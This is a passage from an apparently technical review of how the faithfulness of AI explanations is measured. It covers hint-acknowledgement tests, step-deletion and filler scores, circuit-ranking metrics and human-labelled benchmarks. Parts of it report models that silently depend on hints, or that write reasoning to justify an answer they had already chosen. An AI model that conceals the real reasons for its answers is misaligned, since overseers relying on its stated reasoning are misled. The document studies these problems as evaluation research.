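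The judges can have similar rates and still disagree about individual cases. For the grader hint, their rates differed by 2.9 points, but they disagreed on 543 cases, or 19%. The disagreements went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking of models. Qwen3.5-27B came first with the pipeline, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B moved from ninth to third. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

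### Mention and dependence

Young attributes much of the disagreement to the difference between mentioning a hint and depending on it. Suppose the reasoning mentions that the professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry, and adds that this analysis also leads to B. The keyword search matches the word "professor" and returns yes. Sonnet is supposed to return yes only if the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer, so it returns no, because the reason given is the chemistry.

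Both readings are defensible. Someone who wants to know whether a model received outside suggestions only needs it to mention the hint. But someone who wants to know why it chose B may be misled. The model gave a different answer before it saw the hint, so its claim to have reached B independently is doubtful. Neither judge can tell whether the hint caused the answer, since both see only the text.

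The pipeline's panel received the same instructions as Sonnet, including the question of whether the hint was "load-bearing". But reasoning that matched a keyword was never sent to the panel, so a mention alone was enough to pass. The pipeline's strictness therefore depended on how Young combined the judges as well as on the instructions.

For the professor hint, mention and dependence work much like a low and a high cutoff on one scale, because the lenient judge accepted almost every case that the strict one did. The pipeline rejected only 2 of the 1,097 cases that Sonnet accepted. For metadata tags, the pipeline rejected 297 of the 1,070 cases that Sonnet accepted, so neither judge is simply stricter. The judges also differ there in what they recognise as a mention. In Young's example, the reasoning says that D best fits "the expected format". Sonnet counts this as an indirect reference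 to the tags, but it matches none of the pipeline's keywords.

### What one judge can compare

When Sonnet judged every model, the faithfulness rates in *Lie to Me* ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. All models received the same questions and hints, and the standard errors of these two rates are only about 2 points and 1 point, so the 50-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The pipeline also ranked Seed last and DeepSeek-V3.2 near the top.

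Smaller gaps are less informative. Step-3.5-Flash scored 75.3% and DeepSeek-R1 74.8%, a half-point difference with a standard error of 2 points. Even a large gap may partly reflect which hints worked on each model, so rates for a single type of hint make a better comparison. Results also depend on the standard chosen, even with a fixed judge. Qwen3.5-27B nearly always mentions the hint but often doesn't credit it for the answer, so it does well if the standard is mentioning the hint but only moderately if the standard is acknowledging dependence on it.

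This affects one of Young's main conclusions, that models acknowledge hints based on social pressure least often. With Sonnet, the earlier-conversation and professor hints have the two lowest acknowledgement rates, but with the pipeline, the professor hint has the highest. Only the result for the earlier conversation is fairly robust, since its rate is the lowest with Sonnet and the second lowest with the pipeline.

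Comparisons between studies are harder still. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported an acknowledgement rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 74.8% from Young's Sonnet judge and 94.8% from the pipeline. The rates differed even though Chen and colleagues also used a Sonnet model as the judge. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement.

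Researchers also have to decide which text the judge reads. A rougher keyword search found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they had acknowledged in their reasoning. But a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show that models omit the hint selectively.

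### Influence that the text doesn't name

Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought isn't necessarily unfaithful just because it doesn't mention a hint. A short text can't include everything that influenced a computation spread over many components, so leaving out the hint may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. They also argue that a hint can change the answer by changing the reasoning, even if the reasoning never mentions it.

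To test this, they took chains of thought that didn't mention the hint and split its influence into two parts. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hinted question, original reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted reasoning) − p(original question, original reasoning)

"Hinted reasoning" is what the model wrote after seeing the hint. Suppose p is 0.10 with the original question and reasoning. If adding only the hint to the question raises p to 0.25, the direct effect is 0.15. If keeping the original question but swapping in the hinted reasoning raises p to 0.60, the indirect effect is 0.50. The hint would then work mainly through the reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't mention the professor.

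With the professor hint, the indirect effect differed reliably from zero for all three small models on all three tasks. Direct effects were generally larger than indirect effects when metadata tags gave the answer, and smaller when black squares marked it. In the larger model Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning produced with the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

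These results are good evidence that the text can affect the answer. They are weaker evidence that its argument does, because if the hinted reasoning ends by naming the target, the model may just copy it.

Zaman and Srivastava also applied other tests to the chains that the hint test had flagged. For gemma-3-4b with the professor hint, replacing the reasoning with three dots changed the answer in 531 of 1,181 flagged cases on the easy science questions. These chains pass the filler test, but they could still mislead a reader. In one example, the model given the hint reinterprets an electrical path as a physical path that must stay clear. It may have used that reinterpretation to reach its answer, but nothing in the text shows that a hint prompted it.

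Their last argument is that models acknowledge hints more often when they get more attempts. They sampled 128 chains of thought per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If c of the n kept chains acknowledge the hint, the chance of finding at least one acknowledgement among k of them is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. For gemma-3-4b and the professor hint, this came close to 0.9 at k = 16. With the other two hints it hardly rose for most models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incomplete reporting, because more samples shouldn't help if the model were truly unfaithful.

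But the measure rises with k whenever a model occasionally acknowledges the hint. At 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 independent attempts is 81%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is 1.6%, which would look flat on a graph. The different curves may only reflect different rates per attempt. They do show that gemma-3-4b can mention the professor, but the chance that a single chain of thought does so is the rate for k = 1.

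The objection still limits what we can conclude from a low acknowledgement rate. If the rate is 20% and the judge is reliable, the model failed to report a factor that changed its answer in 80% of the kept cases. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the text to find such factors. But it doesn't show that 80% of the chains were irrelevant to the answer, or that the steps they describe played no part in it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore consider the hint test a useful measure of reporting, and recommend using it together with tests that alter the reasoning.

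### Cutoffs on answer probability and word overlap

Some researchers try to detect when a model has settled on its answer without relying on what it writes. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens, which converts activations inside the model into token probabilities as if they were its final output. They measured the probability of the correct answer after each reasoning step and counted the model as committed if that probability was above 0.3. Their early commitment rate is the share of questions on which the model commits by the midpoint of its reasoning.

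Their main score is the share of steps at which this commitment label matches the text. The two match if the model is committed and the text has stated the correct answer, or if neither is true. The score averaged 61.9% over nine models and seven benchmarks. To check the cutoff, Li and colleagues moved it from 0.1 to 0.5 for eight of the models. The average changed by less than 0.003, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

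That is reassuring for the agreement score but not for the early commitment rate. Raising the cutoff turns some committed steps into uncommitted ones. This improves agreement at steps where the text hasn't yet stated the answer and worsens it at steps where the text has, so the changes can cancel out. The early commitment rate can only fall as the cutoff rises, so it would need its own check.

The label is also narrower than "commitment" suggests. A token with a probability of 0.3 may not be the most likely one. Because Li and colleagues track the correct answer, a model that settles early on a wrong answer counts as uncommitted.

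Li and colleagues use another cutoff to define "confabulated" steps, where the commitment label and the text disagree and the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02. These steps made up 58.0% of all detected mismatches. Li and colleagues chose the cutoffs for the mismatch categories using 50 held-out examples, then varied them by up to 50% in either direction. They report that, at each setting, the categories' shares differed between two groups of models by at most about 3.5 percentage points, but this difference could stay small even if the shares in both groups changed a lot.

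A fixed cutoff can also fail on a particular model. Gemma 3 27B compresses its logits, so the detectors for most other categories did not trigger, and all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated steps. Excluding this model lowers the overall share of confabulated steps only to 56.5%, but the model's own result is an artefact of the cutoffs.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can*, score faithfulness from the words of the explanation alone. Every explanation starts with 1 point and can earn four more:

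- It contains at least 30% of the question's keywords.
- It contains the predicted answer.
- Its consecutive steps overlap by at least 0.3.
- It uses words such as "because" or "therefore".

The paper gives two reasons for its keyword cutoff: in information retrieval, a Jaccard similarity above 0.3 indicates that two documents are meaningfully related, and studies of working memory suggest that reasoning needs about 30% overlap in content. But Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined, whereas the paper's formula divides it by the number of keywords in the question. If a question has 10 keywords and an explanation has 40, of which 6 are shared, the formula gives 6/10, or 0.6, and the Jaccard similarity is 6/44, or about 0.14. The explanation passes the cutoff, although its Jaccard similarity is below the 0.3 threshold that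 the paper cites.

The score contains no information about how the model reached its answer, and a better-justified cutoff would not fix this larger problem. An explanation can earn all five points by repeating the question's words, stating the answer and using "therefore". The 600-million-parameter model that Sahoo and colleagues tested averaged 4.32 out of 5. They counted an explanation as hallucinated only if it scored at most 2 for faithfulness and at least 4 for plausibility, and 0.5% of cases met both conditions. The plausibility score also rewards reused keywords and overlap between neighbouring sentences, so an explanation that scores high on one measure will rarely score low on the other.

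### Labelling steps as true or decorative

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, score individual reasoning steps. They slightly change the numbers in a step and measure how far this moves the probability of the model's original answer. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

True Thinking Score = ½ × (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

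Suppose altering a step lowers the probability from 0.96 to 0.94 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are damaged. The score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The step adds little when the earlier steps are intact, but the model can use it when they are damaged.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is at most 0.005, meaning that the two changes add up to no more than one percentage point. On a set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of steps from Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 were decorative. The score is continuous, however, and most steps have low scores. For a 7-billion-parameter model on competition problems, the average was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. A step at 0.006 is not decorative by this rule, but its effect is much closer to a decorative step's than to that of a step at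 0.3. A step can also count as decorative because the model is very confident, since probabilities near 1 barely move.

Deleting steps gives some support for using the score to rank them, but not for choosing 0.005 as the cutoff. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy when Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. Only about 30% of this model's steps were decorative by the 0.005 rule, so the lowest-scoring half included many steps above the cutoff.

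Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, apply similar labels to a model's reasoning on a whole task. They delete one sentence at a time and define necessity as the share of deletions that change the answer. They also measure how much reasoning raises accuracy over answering directly.

| Label | Gain in accuracy | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | More than 20 points | More than 20% |
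| Scaffolding | More than 20 points | At most 20% |
| Decorative | At most 20 points | At most 20% |

On GSM8K arithmetic problems, Kimi-K2.5 gained 94 points from reasoning, but deleting a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time, so its reasoning there counts as scaffolding. MiniMax-M2.5 had a necessity of 28.4% on the same problems, above the 20% cutoff but below a 30% "faithfulness threshold" that Basu and Chakraborty use in a chart.

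The researchers describe their labels as robust to the cutoff. When they raised it from 20% to 35%, the number of model and task pairs in one category, apparently those below the cutoff, rose from 12 to 14 out of 18. Correcting the program that extracts answers had a much larger effect in one case. The program had searched for topic names in a fixed order and picked up incidental mentions in long reasoning. After the correction, Claude Opus's necessity on a news classification task fell from 73% to 3.5%, and its accuracy rose from 27% to 86%. No cutoff in the range they tested would have prevented the wrong label.

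Low necessity can also result from redundant reasoning, as Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting a step can break at most one of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. By this inequality, GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% when classifying the sentiment of film reviews means that k is at most 1,000, but they infer that it is at least 1,000, an absurd number. Two complete routes would be enough to reduce necessity to zero, just as ablating one of two identical circuits changes nothing.

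## Checking the scores against known mechanisms and human labels

A higher faithfulness score should mean a better explanation. Checking this requires another way to tell which of two explanations is better. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) examines how far the existing chain-of-thought measures agree when a model is trained to do well on one of them. But comparing measures with each other is not enough, because they can agree and still be wrong. Angdembay and colleagues describe a signal that correlated at 0.87 with a common step-removal score but did no better than chance at matching human labels.

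### Four imperfect standards

| Standard | What the researcher knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network with a built-in mechanism | Which components compute the answer | It may not resemble a naturally trained model |
| Behaviour on new prompts | Whether a circuit gives the model's answers | A different mechanism can give the same answers |
| Model altered to reason in a known way | A fact or hint the model should be relying on | The alteration may fail, and it covers only one kind of reason |
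| Human annotation | Whether the text looks like real reasoning | Annotators can't see the model's computation |

For circuits, the first standard comes from the Tracr models and from InterpBench, a benchmark of small semi-synthetic transformers, each with a specified circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that results on such models may not transfer to naturally trained ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* raises a similar concern about chains of thought, where constructed cases with a "ground truth" remain tied to particular tasks.

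### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness scores pick the better of two circuits. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that neither could win by containing more of the model. Each comparison had three steps:

1. Score both circuits on 100 prompts by their KL divergence from the intact model.
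2. On 100 other prompts, record how often each circuit gives the same answer as the intact model.
3. Count the pair as misranked if the KL score prefers the circuit that agrees with the model less often.

In the first step they replaced activations outside the circuit with resampled ones, averages or zeros. In the second step they always used resampled ones. (For Greater-Than, the second step counts valid year endings instead of matching answers.)

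In the first experiment, which used no search algorithm, Geng and colleagues took known circuits for fourteen tasks, ten from InterpBench and four from ordinary pretrained models. They randomly swapped from one component up to 75% of the components in each circuit for others, then compared the resulting circuits with each other. The table shows the share of pairs that KL misranked on the four pretrained-model tasks.

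| Task | Resampled | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

With zeros on Greater-Than, KL ranked circuits less accurately than chance. When it ranked the wrong circuit higher, that circuit gave a valid ending 25.5 percentage points less often, on average, than the one ranked below it. On indirect object identification, however, averages caused more misrankings than zeros.

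Across the four tasks, KL with resampled activations misranked 2,879 of about 50,500 pairs (5.7%), but the circuit it ranked higher did worse by five points or more in only 333 pairs (0.7% of the total). When activations were replaced with zeros instead, KL misranked 32% of pairs, including 21% of all pairs where the gap was at least five points.

In the second experiment, the circuits came from four search methods: ACDC, edge attribution patching, its variant with averaged gradients (EAP-IG), and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep. Geng and colleagues ran each method 30 times per task and compared circuits found by the same method. On the four pretrained-model tasks, KL with resampled activations misranked 13.2% of pairs for Edge-SP, 15.9% for edge attribution patching, 20.6% for ACDC and 24.4% for EAP-IG. For all methods together, switching from KL to another measure lowered the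 rate only slightly, from 18.0% to 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference. Replacing activations with averages instead of resampled values raised the KL rate to 27.6%, and replacing them with zeros raised it to 41.2%.

The rates from the second experiment are higher than those from the first because search methods tend to return circuits of similar quality, which are harder to rank. With resampled activations, the wrongly preferred circuits were only 0.9 to 2.0 points worse on average. Geng and colleagues tested each circuit on 100 prompts with three replacements per prompt, so one point corresponds to three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs would probably change order on a new set of prompts. A researcher who follows the score will often pick the slightly worse of two similar circuits, but will seldom pick a much worse one as long as the replacement values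 are resampled.

### Restoring the missing signals

Geng and colleagues blame the misrankings on what they call context distortion. A circuit may score well because its components still work with the replacement values they receive during the test, rather than because it does what the model does.

To test this, they selected 100 pairs in which the KL score ranked the wrong circuit higher on both sets of prompts and that circuit did worse by at least half a point. They then restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside the circuits and recomputed the KL scores. They had sorted these connections into groups, and for each pair they tried up to 50 random selections of between 5% and 80% of the groups. A selection counted as a repair only if it also corrected the ranking on prompts not used in the search. They found repairs for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the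 50 that came from resampled activations. In 60 pairs, restoring the smallest share was enough, typically a single group of about 17 connections.

This shows that the order of two circuits can depend on a few signals from outside them, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original mistakes. If each random selection had an even chance of reversing the order, at least one in ten attempts would succeed 99.9% of the time. Checking the repair on new prompts rules out a fluke of the particular prompts, but it doesn't show that restoring signals favours the better circuit. Running the same search on pairs that KL had ranked correctly would be a direct control. If those reversed just as easily, the result would only show that rankings are fragile. Geng and colleagues point out that the restored signals may supply information the circuit could not have computed.

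### Is answer agreement a fair standard?

The standard in these experiments is also an ablation test. A KL score with resampled activations uses the same kind of replacement as the standard, but a score with zeros does not. Part of the rise from 4.4% to 53.4% on Greater-Than may therefore occur because zeros and resampling require the circuit to do different things, as in Miller and colleagues' Tracr example.

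The circuit for Python documentation shows how much the standard depends on this choice. In the misranking study, the circuit gave the model's answer on only 34% of prompts. In a related study, described below, the published circuit agreed with the model on 77.1% of the prompts the model answers correctly with averages as replacement values, but on 47.2% with resampled activations. Low agreement on this task may therefore be due more to the replacement values than to the circuit.

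InterpBench provides a partial check, because its mechanisms are known. On most of its tasks, matching the known mechanism and reproducing the model's answers go together. The known circuits gave the intact model's answer at least 97% of the time, and agreement generally fell as more of their components were swapped out. On one task with zero ablation, however, KL scored an altered circuit better than the known one in 71.7% of comparisons. These altered circuits agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often than the known one, so the KL score was wrong by both standards.

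When differences are small, the circuit that agrees with the model most often may not be the one that best matches the known mechanism. On all ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits from EAP-IG agreed with the model at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. On one task they agreed 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit, so judging by agreement alone would make the real mechanism the worse explanation there. The comparison is a little unfair to the known circuits, because InterpBench specifies them by component and Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each component. This turned 30 listed edges into 587 in one task, and a search allowed the same number of edges could have chosen more useful ones.

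Agreement also ignores confidence, as the answer-change rate does, so KL may be more accurate when two circuits differ only on prompts where the model is almost undecided. Answer agreement is therefore a reasonable minimum requirement, and a loss of 25 or 60 points is a good reason to reject a circuit, but a loss of one point is not.

### Circuits and the model's errors

Agreement averaged over all prompts is also a poor measure of whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, if those errors are rare. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 indirect object identification sentences. A circuit that always chose the right name would match the model 99.1% of the time but reproduce none of these errors.

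Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore split agreement into two numbers. Correct agreement is the share of the model's right answers that the circuit also gives. Error agreement is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the circuit gives the same wrong answer. (Most of these researchers also worked on the misranking study, so the two are not independent.) With averages as replacement values, four circuits for this task had the following results:

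| Circuit | Faithfulness ratio | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, another learned selection of edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Picking one of the two names at random would reproduce half of the errors. These circuits do worse because they favour the right name even when the model doesn't. The three automatic searches all used KL divergence from the model's output, so matching the whole distribution did not prevent this bias.

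Readers have to consider error agreement together with correct agreement, because a circuit can also reproduce more errors by becoming less reliable. With resampled activations, the hand-built circuit's error agreement rose to 40.6%, but its correct agreement fell to 91.2%. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in an ACDC search, error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0% and correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

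Circuits may reproduce errors less well because the model is often nearly undecided when it makes them. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers where the model's top two options were just as close. For Llama-3.1-8B on difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the edges had a correct agreement of 80.0% overall but only 46.7% on the matched prompts, below its error agreement of 54.9%. This circuit's apparent weakness on errors was therefore due to how close the options were. On indirect object identification, however, a gap remained for every circuit after matching.

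Some of the missing errors come from attention heads that the hand-built circuit leaves out. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads to add and selected 63 combinations of head and token position. On 26,000 new sentences, 225 of which the model got wrong, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while correct agreement fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions with the same structure raised error agreement to at most 41.3%, and tilting the output towards the repeated name, with the same loss of correct agreement, raised it to 20.4%.

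The added heads partly explain the model's errors. Many of them carry information about the object in the sentence, which should not affect who receives it. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read from the object word, such as "bone", with what they would have read from "snack". The circuit then returned to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors.

Overall, the larger circuit matched the model on 98.7% of the new sentences and the original circuit matched it on 98.6%. A researcher who looked only at overall agreement would see no reason to add 63 combinations of head and position to a circuit of 26 heads. The value of the addition depends on whether the circuit is meant to explain GPT-2's failures as well as how it does the task.

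### Human labels for chains of thought

Nobody has compiled a known reasoning process into a large language model that writes chains of thought, so researchers have turned to human annotators. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on logic, algebra, common misconceptions and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or unfaithful. They looked for visible signs that the reasoning was written to justify an answer already chosen or that its steps didn't connect, and the most common sign was a skipped step.

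Shen and colleagues then turned the results of eleven tests into yes-or-no verdicts and compared those verdicts with the labels. The table summarises agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) for five tests over the 16 combinations of model and question set.

| Test | Median kappa | Lowest and highest | Combinations below 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted mistakes | 0.20 | −0.15 to 0.54 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.16 | −0.17 to 0.36 | 2 |
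| Shuffled answer options | 0.06 | −0.20 to 0.23 | 5 |
| Early answering (truncation) | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.39 | 7 |
| Removed steps | −0.01 | −0.16 to 0.46 | 8 |

A sixth test, which checks whether the answer's probability grows as the reasoning proceeds, scored below zero in seven of the eight combinations for which Shen and colleagues could compute it. A language model that judged the whole chain did much better, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.67 on logic and algebra.

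The judge had an advantage partly because its instructions described the same two problems that the annotators looked for, and it saw the same text. Its success shows that a language model can reproduce this kind of human judgement, but that judgement may be wrong about the model being tested. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here, since annotators who can't see the model's computation can only assess how the reasoning looks.

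In one published example, a model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it is not an abbreviation, and chose the right option. The annotators labelled this unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although the conclusion follows from the etymology.

The labels look more reliable than they are. Shen and colleagues report high agreement between the annotators, with kappas from 0.81 to 0.97, but only for the final labels, after the annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded cases they couldn't resolve. The labels also changed between versions, from 185 correct answers with unfaithful reasoning in the paper to 107 in a later release, even though that release has more labelled chains in total. Its documentation also had the codes for right and wrong answers reversed until July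 2026, when Angdembay and colleagues and another user reported the problem.

### Why the step-removal score points the wrong way

Angdembay and colleagues used the later release to audit individual measures without choosing a cutoff. They report AUROC, the chance that a measure rates a random unfaithful chain as less faithful than a random faithful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The step-removal score comes with the benchmark and is the average change in the answer's probability when one step is missing:

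score = (1/T) Σ |p(answer, all steps) − p(answer, without step i)|, where the sum runs over all T steps

A high score is supposed to mean faithful reasoning.

| Signal | All chains | Right answers only | Wrong answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
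| The answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Prompted judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.782 | 0.830 | 0.679 |

(The judge's row covers 1,303 chains from four models, and the others cover 633 chains from two.)

The step-removal score does worse than chance, rating the unfaithful chain as the more faithful one in 65% of pairs. A wrong answer is a better sign of unfaithfulness than any of the automatic measures, although it doesn't measure the reasoning. Across the benchmark, 69% of unfaithful chains and 29% of faithful ones end in a wrong answer. For a yes-or-no signal, this gives an AUROC of ½ × (1 + 0.69 − 0.29), or 0.70. The annotators may have seen which answers were wrong, in which case some of this link comes from how they judged the chains. In the earlier version of the labels, only 52% of unfaithful chains had wrong answers.

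Splitting the chains by whether their answers are correct removes this link. Most signals are somewhat informative among chains with correct answers, and the step-removal score is clearly inverted there. When the answer is wrong, no automatic measure is detectably better than guessing, and only the judge still separates honest mistakes from unfaithful ones.

Angdembay and colleagues attribute the inversion to how strongly the answer depends on the text. A model that has solved a problem can fill in a missing step, so its answer hardly changes and the score is low. A model that is justifying an answer it could not derive can't do this, so removing a step changes its answer more. The average scores fit this account. Faithful chains with right answers had the lowest average, 0.230, and unfaithful chains with right answers the highest, 0.405. Both groups with wrong answers fell in between, at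 0.371 and 0.397. The inversion hardly changed after a correction for the number of steps, so chain length doesn't explain it.

The example of the Huhulians' televisions had the same problem. The score measures whether the model depends on the text, and the models in this sample depended least on the text that annotators trusted most.

The inversion doesn't depend entirely on the annotators. Angdembay and colleagues also computed the score on the algebra problems from their hint experiment, where the unfaithful chains are those in which a hint changed a wrong answer into the right one without being mentioned. The AUROC was 0.389 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.251 for Qwen-2.5-7B. But the faithful chains came from problems the models had solved without help, which were also the easier ones. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge that a score that falls when a model doesn't need its reasoning would be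 inverted on such data whether or not the chains were faithful. The experiment is therefore better evidence for their explanation of the inversion than for the accuracy of the labels.

### Models edited to have known reasons

A cleaner comparison would keep the question and the answer the same and change only the reason for the answer. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by editing one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first.

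They show one of the copies both explanations and check which explanation a measure scores higher. Causal diagnosticity is the share of cases in which the faithful explanation scores higher, and random scores would give 0.5. They test two models on four tasks (fact checking, analogies, object counting and multi-step questions). For each measure, they use the change in the answer's probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict.

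| Measure | Fact checking, Qwen2.5-7B | Fact checking, Gemma-2-9B | Range over all eight tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.286 to 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.266 to 0.824 |
| Inserted mistakes | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.405 to 0.599 |
| Paraphrase | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.509 to 0.609 |

Only paraphrasing stayed above 0.5 throughout, and the difference from 0.5 was statistically significant in five of its eight tests. No measure was significantly better than guessing on the multi-step questions.

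Paraphrasing also did comparatively well against the human labels, but the two results support different tests. Zaman and Srivastava count a changed answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning, as Lanham and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues use paraphrases that may distort the meaning, and count a changed answer as a sign of faithful reasoning.

These results depend on whether the edits worked. If an edit worked, the faithful explanation should be less surprising to the edited model than the unfaithful one. This was nearly always true for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies, so the labels for analogies are doubtful. Failed edits therefore can't explain why, on fact checking, the filler test works on Qwen but scores in the wrong direction on Gemma. The results also depend on how the model is edited. The edits in the table are statements in the prompt. When Zaman and Srivastava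 changed Qwen's weights instead, the filler test fell from 0.824 to 0.459.

They also conclude that graded measures work better than yes-or-no ones, since the yes-or-no version of the filler test scored only 0.008 on fact checking with Qwen. But a measure earns a point only if it scores the faithful explanation strictly higher, so a yes-or-no test earns nothing when it gives both explanations the same result, and its chance level is not 0.5. The low score means the test almost never distinguished the two explanations, not that it scored the unfaithful one higher.

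*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) also uses constructed ground truth and gives similar results. According to Angdembay and colleagues, it reports AUROCs below 0.5 for measures that perturb the reasoning.

Constructed cases may not resemble the unfaithfulness that occurs naturally. Angdembay and colleagues trained simple classifiers on Llama's activations to recognise two kinds of constructed unfaithfulness, then applied them to chains with wrong answers from the human-labelled set. A classifier trained on chains the model wrote to justify an answer it was given had an average AUROC of 0.431. One trained on chains where an unmentioned hint changed the answer reached 0.616. The first kind is easier to produce in quantity, but at least in this test it was a poor substitute for the unfaithfulness that annotators had labelled.

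### What a below-chance score does to a cutoff

When activations are replaced with resampled ones, KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference usually rank two circuits correctly if one is much better than the other. A cutoff on these scores can therefore screen out badly damaged circuits, but it can't show which of two good ones is better. When activations are replaced with zeros, the ranking can be no better than chance, so a cutoff that worked with one replacement value may not work with another.

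For chains of thought, no measure that alters the reasoning passed every check. Inserted mistakes and paraphrases agree weakly with human labels, and step removal ranks chains backwards where the answers are right. If a score ranks backwards, changing the cutoff doesn't help. Suppose that the step-removal scores of faithful and unfaithful chains both follow bell curves of the same width. An AUROC of 0.349 then means that the average unfaithful chain scores about 0.55 standard deviations higher than the average faithful one. About 35% of the chains in the audit were unfaithful, so for 1,000 chains the result would be:

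| Cutoff | Faithful chains accepted | Unfaithful chains accepted | Unfaithful share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 650 | 350 | 35% |
| Accepts half of the faithful chains | 325 | 248 | 43% |
| Accepts a tenth of the faithful chains | 65 | 81 | 55% |

Raising the cutoff makes the accepted chains less trustworthy, and someone who raised it to be cautious would do better without the score.

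Accepting chains with low scores instead would raise the AUROC to 0.651 on these data. But Angdembay and colleagues knew to reverse the score only because they had the labels, and on wrong answers the reversed score's AUROC is still only 0.530, close to guessing. The right direction can also differ between models. In Zaman and Srivastava's fact-checking task, the filler test favours the faithful explanation 82% of the time on Qwen but 28% of the time on Gemma, so reversing it to suit Gemma would make it wrong most of the time on Qwen.

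## Graded and binary definitions of faithfulness

Circuit researchers mostly report faithfulness as a number, while many chain-of-thought researchers label each text faithful or unfaithful. Both groups cite Jacovi and Goldberg, who argued in 2020 for abandoning a yes-or-no standard. But "graded" can mean several things, and even with a graded score, someone eventually has to make a decision.

### The argument against a yes-or-no standard

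Jacovi and Goldberg found that earlier evaluations of explanation methods relied on three assumptions, which they described without defending:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method is therefore unfaithful if it explains two such models differently.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if its explanations differ when the inputs and outputs are alike.
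- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A method is therefore unfaithful if deleting the words it marks as important leaves the decision unchanged.

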